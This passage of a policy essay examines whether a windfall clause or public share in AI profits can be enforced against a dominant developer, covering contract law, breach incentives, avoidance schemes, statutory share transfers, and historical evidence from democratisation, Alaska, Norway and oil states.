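Shareholders might instead sue to stop the payment, arguing that it breached the directors' duties. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a Delaware court to protect the distributor's rights under the contract. In 2012 a Delaware judge thought that shareholders challenging the sale of the energy company El Paso would probably win, but refused to rewrite the deal because that would have been unfair to the buyer, Kinder Morgan. But in the Revlon case, the court blocked part of a deal after finding that the favoured bidder had helped to shut out a rival. A distributor with the developer's executives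 on its board might similarly struggle to show that it was an innocent outsider.

Once a windfall has occurred, the distributor can prove its case mostly from the firm's accounts and an official estimate of gross world product. If the firm disputes the figures, a court can order it to hand over documents.

Proving that a firm has given away a windfall before earning it is much harder. The distributor would have to show that a particular AI system was likely to produce enormous profits, but the people who knew most about it would work for the firm and might have avoided writing anything down. The clause could require regular disclosure, but developers may refuse to let outsiders monitor their most valuable research so closely. The auditors in the White House accord check safety controls rather than commercial prospects.

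### What the loss is worth

*England & Wales & Windfalls*, a law student's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that weak remedies are the clause's most serious problem in English law. English courts set damages to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. The loss must be of a kind that was "not unlikely" when the parties signed. If the loss depends on something that has not happened yet, the judge estimates the chance that it would have happened, and ignores the loss if that chance is "remote speculation".

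Neither rule is much of an obstacle after the firm has made its $5 trillion, as the student accepts. But suppose the firm had secretly sold the crucial system a year earlier to a company that had not signed the clause. Payments of $488 billion a year, starting in a year and discounted at 10 percent, would be worth about $4.9 trillion. If insiders gave the system an 80 percent chance of success, the distributor would have lost a claim worth $3.9 trillion. A judge who put the chance at 2 percent would award $98 billion, and one who considered success too remote and speculative would award nothing.

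English courts usually value a loss at the date of the breach. They may use a later date if the claimant first asks for an order to perform the contract, so a slow case could help the distributor by giving the windfall time to appear.

The student suggests that the parties state in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, which might stop the firm from arguing otherwise later. This conflicts with the legal case for letting directors sign, which depends on a windfall being unlikely. The firm's lawyers could quote the directors' own low estimate in court. Calling a windfall unlikely but possible in the contract would avoid the contradiction, but the judge would still have to estimate the chance.

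English courts also refuse to enforce penalties, which are terms that punish a breach out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in the contract. The student thinks a judge would probably strike out the agreed statement as a penalty if it made the firm liable for billions over a windfall that might never come. A term that doubled the bill for late payment would face the same objection.

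The parties may be able to draft around this rule, since it covers what a firm owes for breaking a contract, not the price of doing something the contract allows. The contract could let the firm sell its technology if it pays the distributor a tenth of the sale price. The firm would then owe a definite sum, and nobody would have to estimate what the technology might have earned. Courts look at the substance of such terms, though, so the payment could still be challenged.

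### What a judge can order

A judge can also order specific performance, which means making the firm do what it promised instead of paying damages. English judges do this only when damages would be inadequate, and they may see no need for it when the firm promised only money. They also refuse it for a pure gift, even one made by deed, so the distributor's small payment could matter. A term requiring the judge to order performance would probably not work, because English courts insist on keeping their discretion over this remedy.

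The most damaging limit on enforcement is that a court will not order performance if that would force the firm to break a contract with a buyer or anyone else who dealt with it in good faith. Suppose a large shareholder in company A, which has signed a windfall clause, believes that one division has an 80 percent chance of triggering it, and few other people know. A sells the division to company B, which has not signed, in return for shares in B. A then passes those shares to its own shareholders. They still own part of the technology through B, but A has little left to share.

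To undo the sale, the distributor would have to prove what the division was worth and that both A and B had acted in bad faith. If B honestly thought it was buying an ordinary software business, the distributor could claim only damages, which a sceptical judge might set close to zero. English courts can disregard a sham company set up to dodge a contract. They can also reverse some sales made at very low prices to cheat creditors, but proving that the price was too low again requires valuing what was sold.

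An injunction could block the sale in advance, but a company can instantly transfer its rights in software. *England & Wales & Windfalls* therefore recommends that the firm promise, for example, a day's notice before it exchanges such rights for shares. The distributor would still have only a day to understand the deal and find a judge.

### When it pays to break the contract

Efficient breach means breaking a contract because the expected cost of breach is lower than the cost of performance. Suppose refusing to pay the $488 billion would cost the firm $20 billion in legal fees, whatever the result, and let *q* be the chance that it eventually has to pay in full. It otherwise pays the distributor nothing. In billions of dollars, breach is cheaper if

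20 + *q* × 488 < 488

The firm expects to save money by breaching whenever *q*, the chance of being made to pay, is below 468/488, or about 96 percent. If *q* is 90 percent, the expected saving is about $29 billion.

Other costs can lower the threshold considerably.

| Situation | Breach pays unless the chance of having to pay in full exceeds |
|---|---|
| $20 billion in legal costs | 96% |
| The firm also pays the distributor's $20 billion in legal costs if it loses | 92% |
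| The distributor already holds $400 billion of the firm's money as security | 77% |
| Breach also costs the firm $100 billion in lost staff and customers | 75% |
| The law adds a penalty of 75 percent if the firm loses | 55% |

These calculations leave out delay, which can make breach profitable even for a firm that is certain to lose. Suppose the case takes three years, the firm earns 10 percent a year on the money it has withheld, and the court adds only 5 percent interest. The firm would gain about $85 billion from the delay, far more than its legal costs. The contract should therefore charge interest close to what the firm can earn on its money. A court is less likely to treat that interest as a penalty than it would a doubled bill.

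The two sides might also settle. With a 70 percent chance of losing, the firm would expect to spend $362 billion if it fought the case. If the distributor had $20 billion in legal costs, it would expect to end up with $322 billion. A settlement halfway between those figures would be $342 billion, so the public would lose nearly a third of its money without the firm winning in court.

### Trillions for lawyers

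In 2020, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike wrote a critique of the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe, the proposal's lead author, published with Leike's permission as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (2022). Leike imagined a firm with $11 trillion in yearly profits and argued that it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for one year. If its opponents had spent $10 million drafting the clause, the firm could outspend them by a million to one.

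The $10 trillion figure is too high for the schedule O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. At 2018 values, the firm would owe about $2.8 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. Even that sum would be about 280,000 times the cost of drafting.

Leike looked for lawsuits with a similar gap in spending between the two sides. American states spent more than $8 billion on legal fees in their case against the tobacco companies, which agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years. In the British "McLibel" case, two campaigners spent about £30,000 defending themselves against McDonald's, which reportedly spent several million. The campaigners lost, though the judge upheld some of their claims. Even in that case, the gap was less than a thousand to one, so Leike concluded that nobody knows whether courts could cope with a much larger one.

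Brad West, a commenter, replied that spending more on lawyers brings diminishing returns. Once both sides have good lawyers and have gone through the evidence, he argued, the result depends more on the facts and the judge than on another billion dollars. This is a good answer for a trial over unpaid money, but it is less reassuring about loopholes, because the firm can spend decades looking for one gap in a contract that its opponents can no longer change.

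Leike also compares the cost of drafting the clause with the cost of a later lawsuit, by which time the distributor could be rich too. Richard Ngo, whose point Leike included, noted that the recipients would also have reason to spend trillions defending the clause if they could raise the money. Paolo Bova suggested that wealthy governments might help them, though he was unsure those governments would prioritize it. O'Keefe, who was not very convinced by Leike's critique, wants the developer to pay the legal costs of anyone who enforces the clause.

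A distributor with a strong claim could probably find money elsewhere. An investor who paid $5 billion to fund the lawsuit for 5 percent of the winnings would break even if the chance of winning were about 20 percent. The distributor may also need the firm's technology. O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving the distributor access to any AI that would give the firm an advantage in court, which would be useful if lawyers on both sides came to depend on AI.

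### Owing less without breaking the contract

A firm could avoid a fight over $488 billion by arranging its affairs so that it owes only $20 billion, for example by moving profits to a subsidiary that never signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they arose. This closes some familiar tax loopholes, since moving profits to another country would not change the amount owed. A separate company owned directly by the founder would be harder to cover, so the clause should also count the profits of companies under common control.

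Paying out the profits as dividends would not reduce the bill, because the clause applies to profit before dividends, but it could leave the firm with no money by the time the distributor won its case. American law normally requires companies to account for their debts before paying dividends, and English companies can pay dividends only out of profits. Paying the founder a large salary would be a more effective way to avoid the clause, because pay counts as a cost in the accounts. In the $5 trillion example, $300 billion in extra pay would save the firm $60 billion in windfall payments, though other shareholders would object if they had the power to.

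O'Keefe and colleagues argue that selling the technology would not help shareholders either, because the sale price would count as profit and the clause would apply to it. If the clause took two-thirds of all profit, for example, shareholders would keep a third of either the firm's earnings from the technology or the sale price. They would gain from a sale only if the buyer paid more than the technology was worth to the firm. A buyer willing to wait longer for returns, such as a government, might do so.

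The Windfall Clause proposes rates that rise with annual profit, so a firm would owe less if it spread its profits over several years. At 2025 values, a firm with no other income that made $3 trillion from selling its technology in one year would owe about $377 billion. If it sold the same technology in three parts over three years, making $1 trillion each year, it would owe only about $26 billion in total. The contract could prevent this by treating linked sales as one. A firm might also hand a division to its shareholders as a separate company. American accounting rules generally record such a spin-off at the division's book value, so the accounts might show no profit.

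Reinvestment is the hardest form of avoidance to block because a growing company has good reasons to reinvest. If the firm with $5 trillion in profit spent another $2.32 trillion on research, its windfall payment would fall from $488 billion to $24 billion. Spending the same amount on data centres would reduce the payment less at first, because companies spread the cost of buildings and machines over several years in their accounts. If the firm spread the cost evenly over five years, the first year's payment would fall by only about $93 billion.

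O'Keefe and colleagues reply that payments rise gradually, with no threshold to stay below. Useful investments should also bring higher profits later, when the clause would apply again. But a firm could keep reinvesting for decades while its owners controlled a growing company. A payment tied to market value would be harder to avoid this way.

American contract law requires both sides to act in good faith, which should rule out the most blatant schemes to evade the clause. English courts have traditionally been hostile to a general duty of this kind. *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends explaining the clause's purpose at the start of the contract, adding specific duties of good faith and prohibiting the obvious ways of evading the clause. These measures could stop a secret sale, but a judge would be reluctant to decide how much research a company really needs.

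The same post describes a smaller risk from competition law. If several developers signed the clause and publicly urged others to follow, British regulators could treat this as an agreement that restricts competition, which would void the contracts. The student thinks this unlikely. But Bova and colleagues want every competitor to sign, and a successful developer might welcome a ruling that freed it from the clause. The maximum fine is 10 percent of worldwide turnover, which for a firm with $10 trillion in revenue would be $1 trillion, or about two years of windfall payments.

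### Shares, security and expert judges

Giving shares to an independent trustee at the start would solve several of these problems. The firm would have no large bill to refuse later, and the trustee would own a fixed number of shares whatever the accounts showed. If the firm sold a division for shares in another company and distributed those shares to its own shareholders, a trustee that owned a tenth of the firm would receive a tenth of them.

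English judges are also more willing to order a firm to hand over promised shares than promised cash, because they often treat shares in a private company as unique. It is still safer to issue the shares immediately, because shareholders who expect a windfall might later vote against issuing them. Under the usual English rules, a majority of shareholders must approve new shares, and 75 percent must agree to waive their own right to buy them first.

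The trustee would still depend on courts to stop the founder from moving profits into another company or selling assets cheaply to friends. In Delaware, lawyers often bring such cases for shareholders and are paid only if they win. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Risky Business* discusses research criticizing these lawyers' fees as excessive, and notes that the research has been promoted by people who want to free tech founders from their duties to minority shareholders. If they succeed, founders will find it easier to profit at a trustee's expense. A trustee without votes also could not make the firm pay a dividend.

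Collateral, which is property the distributor can take if the firm doesn't pay, would reduce what the firm gains by breaking its promise. In the table above, $400 billion in collateral leaves the firm only $88 billion to withhold. A young developer doesn't have that much to set aside, but it could give the distributor a registered claim over its AI systems and patents. A buyer would usually take them subject to that claim, so selling them to an honest buyer might no longer put them out of the distributor's reach. But lenders who had financed the firm's data centres would want their claims to come first. A distributor that seized a dangerous AI system also could not responsibly auction it to the highest bidder.

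O'Keefe would also like to turn the promised payments into a tradable security. Investors who bought part of the claim would have the money and the motive to enforce it, but the public would have sold them some of its windfall.

The contract could leave any valuation to a panel of experts rather than a sceptical judge, and English courts rarely overturn such decisions. The firm would probably insist on experts who doubted that AI would be very profitable, and even fair-minded experts disagree widely about its progress. They would also know less than the firm unless they could see its internal forecasts. A panel is therefore more useful for settling how much a firm owes on profits it has already made than for valuing a system it sold before anyone knew what it could do.

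### Forcing the transfer by law

A statute could avoid the weaknesses of a private contract. Tax officials can demand records, seize property and impose penalties that a court would strike out of a contract. The United States already adds a 75 percent penalty to tax that a company evades by fraud. At that rate, refusing to pay the $488 billion would benefit the firm financially only if its chance of getting caught and losing were below about 55 percent. Openly disputing the law's meaning would not bring this penalty, so the firm would still have a reason to look for loopholes.

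A law can also force a company to issue shares, as Senator Sanders's S. 4825 would. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional. Shareholders would have the clearer complaint, because issuing new shares would take no cash from the company but would halve its existing owners' stakes.

They could argue that the government was taking their property without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make farmers hand over part of their raisin crop, 47 percent in one year, without paying for it. If the Court applied the same rule to AI shares, the government would have to pay their full value, which Sanders's office estimated at about $7 trillion.

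The government would reply that S. 4825 is a tax rather than a taking. But the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax other than an income tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a tax on a few AI companies. Shareholders could argue that a tax on owning a company is direct. The government could answer that it was taxing the business of developing AI through a corporation, and cite *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911), which upheld a tax on doing business as a corporation. That tax was 1 percent of income above $5,000, however, and the Court might not extend the decision to a tax of half a company's shares.

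Congress could avoid most of this by taxing AI profits in cash, at a high rate if necessary. That would be much easier to defend in court, but it would leave every vote with the existing owners. A developer could also issue the shares voluntarily, which would remove the claim that the government had taken them by force. If Congress insisted on a compulsory transfer, the companies would probably ask the courts to suspend it until the case ended, and a leading developer could become much more powerful in the meantime.

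## Whether a claim on profits can replace the leverage of mass cooperation

A court that orders a developer to pay the public $488 billion relies on bank staff to freeze accounts, officials to seize property and police to deal with anyone who resists. A developer with automated guards and little need for anyone's goodwill could ignore the judgment. Payment would then depend on whether somebody could make refusing worse for the developer than paying.

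### Why elites gave people the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of why elites extended the vote centers on a similar problem. In their model of the nineteenth century, a rich elite has all political power and nobody can hold it to its promises. The poor can overthrow it only at certain times, such as during a slump. The elite can then hand out money or extend the vote. But the poor know that if it hands out money and keeps power, it will stop paying once the danger has passed.

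Suppose the poor are four-fifths of the population and earn $40,000 a year each, while the rich earn $340,000 each. The highest tax the economy can bear would raise each poor person's income to $70,000. A revolution would destroy more than half the economy, but the poor would share what was left, giving them $55,000 each. These numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the model.

Suppose also that a serious threat arises about once in 20 years, and that people value a dollar next year at 90 cents today. If the elite pays the maximum during each threat and nothing in between, its promise is equivalent to about $44,000 a year, and the poor would do better by revolting. Democracy would give them $70,000 every year, because they would set the tax themselves. The elite would rather keep power, but it would lose everything in a revolution, so it extends the vote.

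If the threat instead arises in six years out of ten, the same promise is worth about $59,000 a year. That is enough to prevent a revolt, so the elite can pay and keep power. A well-organised public may therefore receive money without gaining the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state while Britain and France were extending the vote. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a paper on why capitalism survives its crises, gives the example of Bismarck, who introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the socialist party.

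The British evidence fits the theory fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform of 1832, told Parliament that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". A second reform, a year after the Hyde Park riots of 1866, raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. *Crisis without Collapse* also cites Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, who found that extensions of the vote across Europe between 1820 and 1938 tended to follow signs of a revolutionary threat. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably contributed too.

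### When a revolt would probably fail

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, every revolt succeeds. An automated security force would make success less likely. In the table, the threat of revolt still arises once in 20 years, and a failed revolt is assumed to leave the rebels with nothing.

| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Value of revolting, per poor person per year | What the elite has to offer |
|---|---|---|
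| 100% | $55,000 | The vote |
| 80% | $44,000 | About $28,000 each in threat years |
| 75% | $41,250 | About $9,000 each in threat years |
| 70% | $38,500 | Nothing |

The offer drops to nothing even when a revolt would still succeed more often than not, because people who earn $40,000 have a lot to lose. People without jobs have less to lose. If AI cut their income to $10,000 and the economy stayed the same size, they would consider revolting whenever the chance of success was above about 18 percent. Desperation would give them some leverage for a while, but a sufficiently capable security force could push the chance below 18 percent too.

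People could also lose the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite can never take it back, because excluding people becomes harder once they have formed political parties. But it may be hard mainly because those people can still strike, riot or refuse to pay tax. Another of their papers, *A Theory of Political Transitions*, points out that higher taxes under democracy give the rich a reason to oppose it. A controller that needed nobody's cooperation could have both the motive and the means to end elections.

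### Nothing to withhold

Suppose a company earns $1 trillion a year and would lose $600 billion of it if its workers walked out. It then automates their jobs and promises the public $200 billion a year from its profits. If the company later quarrels with the public, it can stop paying and be $200 billion better off. The workers had leverage because their leaving would have hurt the company. A share of the profits gives people income, but it doesn't give them anything the company needs that they could withhold.

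The payment may make people less willing to use whatever leverage they still have. In the earlier example, jobless people with $10,000 a year would consider revolting if they had at least an 18 percent chance of success. A profit share of $20,000 would raise that threshold to 55 percent, because they would have $30,000 to lose. The payment would therefore discourage people from resisting while they still had their best chance of winning.

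A promise to share profits can look secure for years before it fails. Suppose the public can now cost the controller $4 trillion a year through strikes, boycotts and lost taxes, and this amount halves every two years. The controller would have good reason to pay $488 billion a year for about six years. After that, refusing would be cheaper than paying, even though the terms of the agreement had not changed.

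Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version of this, in which people might live well on investments or a basic income but lose influence as AI systems make more and more of the economy's decisions. Consumers would keep some influence, since companies respond to people with money, and American households account for about 70 percent of their country's spending. A profit share would help preserve this influence. But if a developer's own payments fund most of its sales to the public, a boycott mainly costs it money it had given away.

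Paying people through the government would also make them depend on it for their income, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. An official could then threaten to withhold a critic's payment, just as the controller could threaten to withhold everyone's.

### When repression is cheaper

Owners who fear a revolt can also spend money on suppressing it. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, model a government that acts for the owners of capital and chooses between public services and repression. Workers are more likely to revolt when capital earns a lot compared with wages. As automation cuts wages, the government has to spend more on services to keep people peaceful, but repression always costs the same fraction of output, so it becomes relatively cheaper.

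In one of the paper's illustrations, repression uses up 65 percent of the economy's output and leaves a 5 percent chance of a successful revolt. Owners who choose it have a 95 percent chance of keeping the other 35 percent, which gives them 33 percent of output on average. The paper's formulas imply that, as the economy nears full automation, owners who share would pay half of output in tax and have about a 62 percent chance of survival. Sharing would give them only 31 percent on average, so they choose repression.

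The outcome is better if the threat is very weak. Owners then never switch to repression, because modest redistribution reduces the danger at little cost. This is more hopeful than the table above, in which a weak public gets nothing. But Acemoglu and colleagues always give workers some chance of success, so their result doesn't cover a public with none. They add that AI surveillance could make repression cheaper. They also find that owners who start out in a democracy become more willing to support a coup as capital accumulates.

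These results are theoretical. In practice, governments have responded to workers' fears of machines in different ways. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Mexico repressed miners who feared losing their jobs, whereas American authorities found new ways to compensate miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943. American miners could stop the coal supply by striking, which they could not have done if the mines had been automated.

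### The case for relying on shares

A supporter of profit sharing could reply that people with a stake in a company will defend that stake. If every adult owned part of a developer, stopping their payments would anger hundreds of millions of people. When Alaska began paying residents a dividend from its oil fund in 1982, Governor Jay Hammond expected the people who received a cheque to stop politicians from raiding the fund.

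Shared ownership gives people a reason to act together, but they still need a way to hurt a controller that ignores them. Their main methods would be votes, strikes and protests, which depend on the leverage that the shares are supposed to replace.

Shares are also easier to lose than the ability to work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that labour is naturally spread across the population, because nobody can accumulate other people's brains, while capital ownership tends to be concentrated. In the early 1990s, Russia gave nearly all its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply. An AI fund could prevent this by making its shares impossible to sell, though people who needed cash might resent the rule.

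Profits could also grow so large that a controller with even slight concern for other people might share them without any pressure. Paying $1,000 a year to each of the world's 8.2 billion people would cost $8.2 trillion, which is 82 percent of a $10 trillion annual profit but less than 1 percent of a $1,000 trillion one.

This is a reason for hope, especially if the controller already cares about the people it would be paying. But those people would depend on its generosity, and a successor might be less kind or attach conditions. The payments might also buy less than expected. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. If companies were willing to pay ten times today's price for land, giving people enough to live on would no longer be cheap.

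A supporter could add that investors and foreign governments who also held shares would help protect the public's, because a controller that cancelled the public's shares would alarm everyone else who relied on it to respect property. This protection would be strongest if the public held the same class of shares as powerful investors, so that the controller could not cut the public's dividends without cutting theirs.

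But the controller can bribe these allies with the public's share of the profits. Suppose a company pays out $100 billion a year, of which the public receives $50 billion, other investors $30 billion and the controller $20 billion. If the controller cancels the public's shares and keeps paying out the same total, the investors' income rises to $60 billion and its own to $40 billion. The investors might still object because the controller could cancel their shares next, but they would have to value protection against that at more than an extra $30 billion a year.

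The most convincing argument is that while the public still has leverage, it can use its control rights to create other checks. Public directors could adopt the foreign data centres and digital keys that Bostrom proposed, or require human staff at important sites. A guarantee to the developer, such as protection from special taxes, could persuade it to accept these checks. They might then make it harder to stop the developer's payments, even after strikes had stopped being effective.

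A dominant developer could try to undo all of this, for example by building secret data centres or replacing the human staff. That would take longer than stopping a payment, which takes one decision, and it might attract attention. The argument is sound if the public acts early enough, but it depends on shared governance, so a public fund with only non-voting shares could not use it.

### Two gloomy forecasts and their critics

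In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that AI could give governments even less reason to invest in ordinary people than oil does, because oil runs out and so gives governments a reason to develop other industries.

Drago and Laine also doubt that the threat of rebellion could replace the leverage of mass cooperation. Rulers who make concessions under pressure can return to repression later, and AI surveillance and cheap drones might defeat any uprising. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to avoid the curse, a view close to Acemoglu and Robinson's.

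In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues forecast that people could lose influence in companies, governments and cultural organisations at about the same time, even if no one intended harm, because each could replace people with AI that worked better. Normally a government can restrain companies, and voters can restrain a government. But a company that had grown rich from AI could use its money to influence both voters and governments, so people should not count on one institution to protect them from another.

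In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that this account makes people too passive. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe how one loss of influence leads to the next but leave out reactions that could slow or reverse the process. People might organise, fight over the technology or reject it, as they have done with earlier inventions. They might also react to what they expect AI to do, well before it can do it, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank.

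If Jedlička is right, the public could demand shared governance while strikes and votes still worked. This objection is a good reason to doubt that people will drift into powerlessness without noticing. It is less reassuring if people organise too late, because a controller that needs nothing from them may not respond to their anger.

The comparison with oil is also questionable. An oil state owns a deposit that nobody can copy, but rivals may be able to build similar AI systems and force down the price. No developer would then have the power that Drago and Laine fear. Developers would also earn less, so a windfall clause or a public stake would raise less money.

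### What oil wealth has done to voters

Alaska offers the closest test of whether people can defend a share of the profits. In 1976, its voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund. The amendment puts at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into the fund and allows the state to use the principal only for investment. An ordinary law set the formula for the yearly dividend. In 1999, when politicians asked whether they could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, 83 percent of voters said no.

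Oil prices collapsed in 2014 and left Alaska with a large budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend formula did not guarantee payment, because the legislature had to approve the money each year and the governor could veto it. A 2018 law let the state use part of the fund's earnings for its general budget, so legislators now have to divide those earnings between the dividend and services such as schools, roads and police.

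Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018. His successor, Mike Dunleavy, had promised to pay the full dividend, but the legislature repeatedly approved less. The dividend rose to $3,284 in 2022, when oil was expensive and the state added an energy payment. It fell back to $1,000 in 2025, when the old formula would have paid well over three times as much.

Alaskans had almost every advantage in defending their dividend. Nearly all of them received it, they could vote out politicians who cut it, and the courts worked. They still lost much of it, partly because some preferred a bigger cheque and others preferred better public services without a state income tax. The fund itself has done much better and was worth around $80 billion in 2025. The constitution protects the fund's principal, so politicians cannot spend it without the voters' consent, but they can cut the dividend without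 asking voters.

Norway, by contrast, pays its citizens no personal dividend. After companies found large oil deposits there in 1969, the state taxed oil profits heavily, took direct stakes in oil fields and in 1990 created a fund that is now worth around $2 trillion. Parliament decides how much to spend, guided by a rule that limits withdrawals over time to the fund's expected return, currently about 3 percent a year. This money covers roughly a quarter of the government's budget, and taxes cover most of the rest.

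Norwegians controlled their state before it became rich from oil, and it still needs their work and taxes, so they have never had to rely on a claim to oil profits as their only source of influence. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can manage a windfall well, but not that people would keep their influence if the windfall paid for everything and machines did the work.

Statistical studies try to separate oil's effect from that of each country's history. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that the more a country depended on oil exports, the less democratic it tended to be. This pattern could appear even if oil did no harm, because a badly run dictatorship may have so few other industries that even a modest amount of oil makes up most of its exports.

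Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to solve this problem in 2011 by following countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income grew. In 2014 Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries. Before then, foreign companies had taken much of the profit, so oil did less to free rulers from relying on taxpayers. The economist Kevin Tsui studied oil discoveries instead, because they depend partly on luck. He found that a country that discovered 100 billion barrels was almost 20 percentage points less democratic after 30 years than its earlier trend suggested.

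On balance, the evidence suggests that oil has helped existing dictatorships survive, at least since the 1970s, but not that it usually destroys established democracies. If Andersen and Ross are right, who receives the money matters a great deal. A public AI fund would give the profits to the government, which might make a weakly accountable government even less dependent on its citizens.

Economists at the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, have suggested that oil states could reduce this danger by paying oil revenue directly to citizens and then taxing some of it back. People might watch public spending more closely if it came out of their own accounts, and the government would again have to persuade them to pay. This could work for AI profits too, but only while people could refuse to pay the tax, because a government that could take the money back automatically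 would not need to persuade anyone.

### Collecting without a court

Companies and governments have sometimes enforced a claim on profits when a court could not. Iran nationalised the British-owned Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951, and the International Court of Justice ruled in 1952 that it had no jurisdiction. The other large oil companies refused to buy Iranian oil and produced more elsewhere, while Britain threatened buyers with lawsuits and had one tanker detained. Iran's oil exports almost stopped. In 1953 Britain and the United States backed a coup that removed Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh.

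Anglo-Iranian got only part of its business back. The 1954 settlement gave it 40 percent of the group of companies that would run Iran's oil industry. The other 60 percent went to American, Dutch and French companies, including several that had joined the boycott. Outsiders had enough leverage to enforce Anglo-Iranian's claim, but they kept much of the benefit, and Iranians lost their elected government in the process.

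A state with its own police and army is the most obvious enforcer against an AI developer. It could seize data centres, arrest managers or cut off the power. But its forces would have to work without the developer's systems. If the army relied on the developer's AI for communications and drones, the developer might be able to switch them off. The public would also still need control over the state, so that the state has a reason to collect the money for the public instead of keeping it or accepting a private deal.

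Rival developers would have a commercial reason to help, since they could win customers from a developer that other companies were boycotting. They could also offer the state AI systems that the boycotted developer did not control. This works only if the rivals are close behind in capability, since customers might not leave a dominant developer whose systems were far better.

Some suppliers can put pressure on a developer faster than others. An electricity company can shut down a data centre at once, unless the developer has its own power station. A chipmaker can only stop the developer from growing, because chips the developer already has will run for years. A supplier would lose its leverage if the developer learned to make the product itself.

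Staff who work for a developer or the state can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues observe that a government can't mistreat its population too badly if it relies on human soldiers and police who come from that population. Technicians who run data centres have similar power over a developer. OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 that threatening to leave can be effective, but they did it to support their chief executive, Sam Altman, whom they helped to bring back. Employees who own shares in a developer would lose money if it paid the public more, so they may not side with the public in a dispute over profits. A rule requiring human operators would preserve their ability to refuse, but rivals without such a rule might have lower costs.

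The controller could also try to buy off anyone who threatened it. If it owes the public $488 billion and a supplier could cost it $1 trillion, it might pay the supplier $100 billion to stay out of the dispute, pay the public nothing, and still save $388 billion.

Several independent enforcers would be harder to bribe. If five of them could each cause that much damage and each wanted $100 billion to do nothing, the controller would have to spend $500 billion, which is more than it owes the public. Each could also extort money from a developer that had kept its promises, so the agreement should state when enforcers may act. They would also have to stay independent of one another, because if the controller bought two of them, it could pay off the other three for $300 billion.
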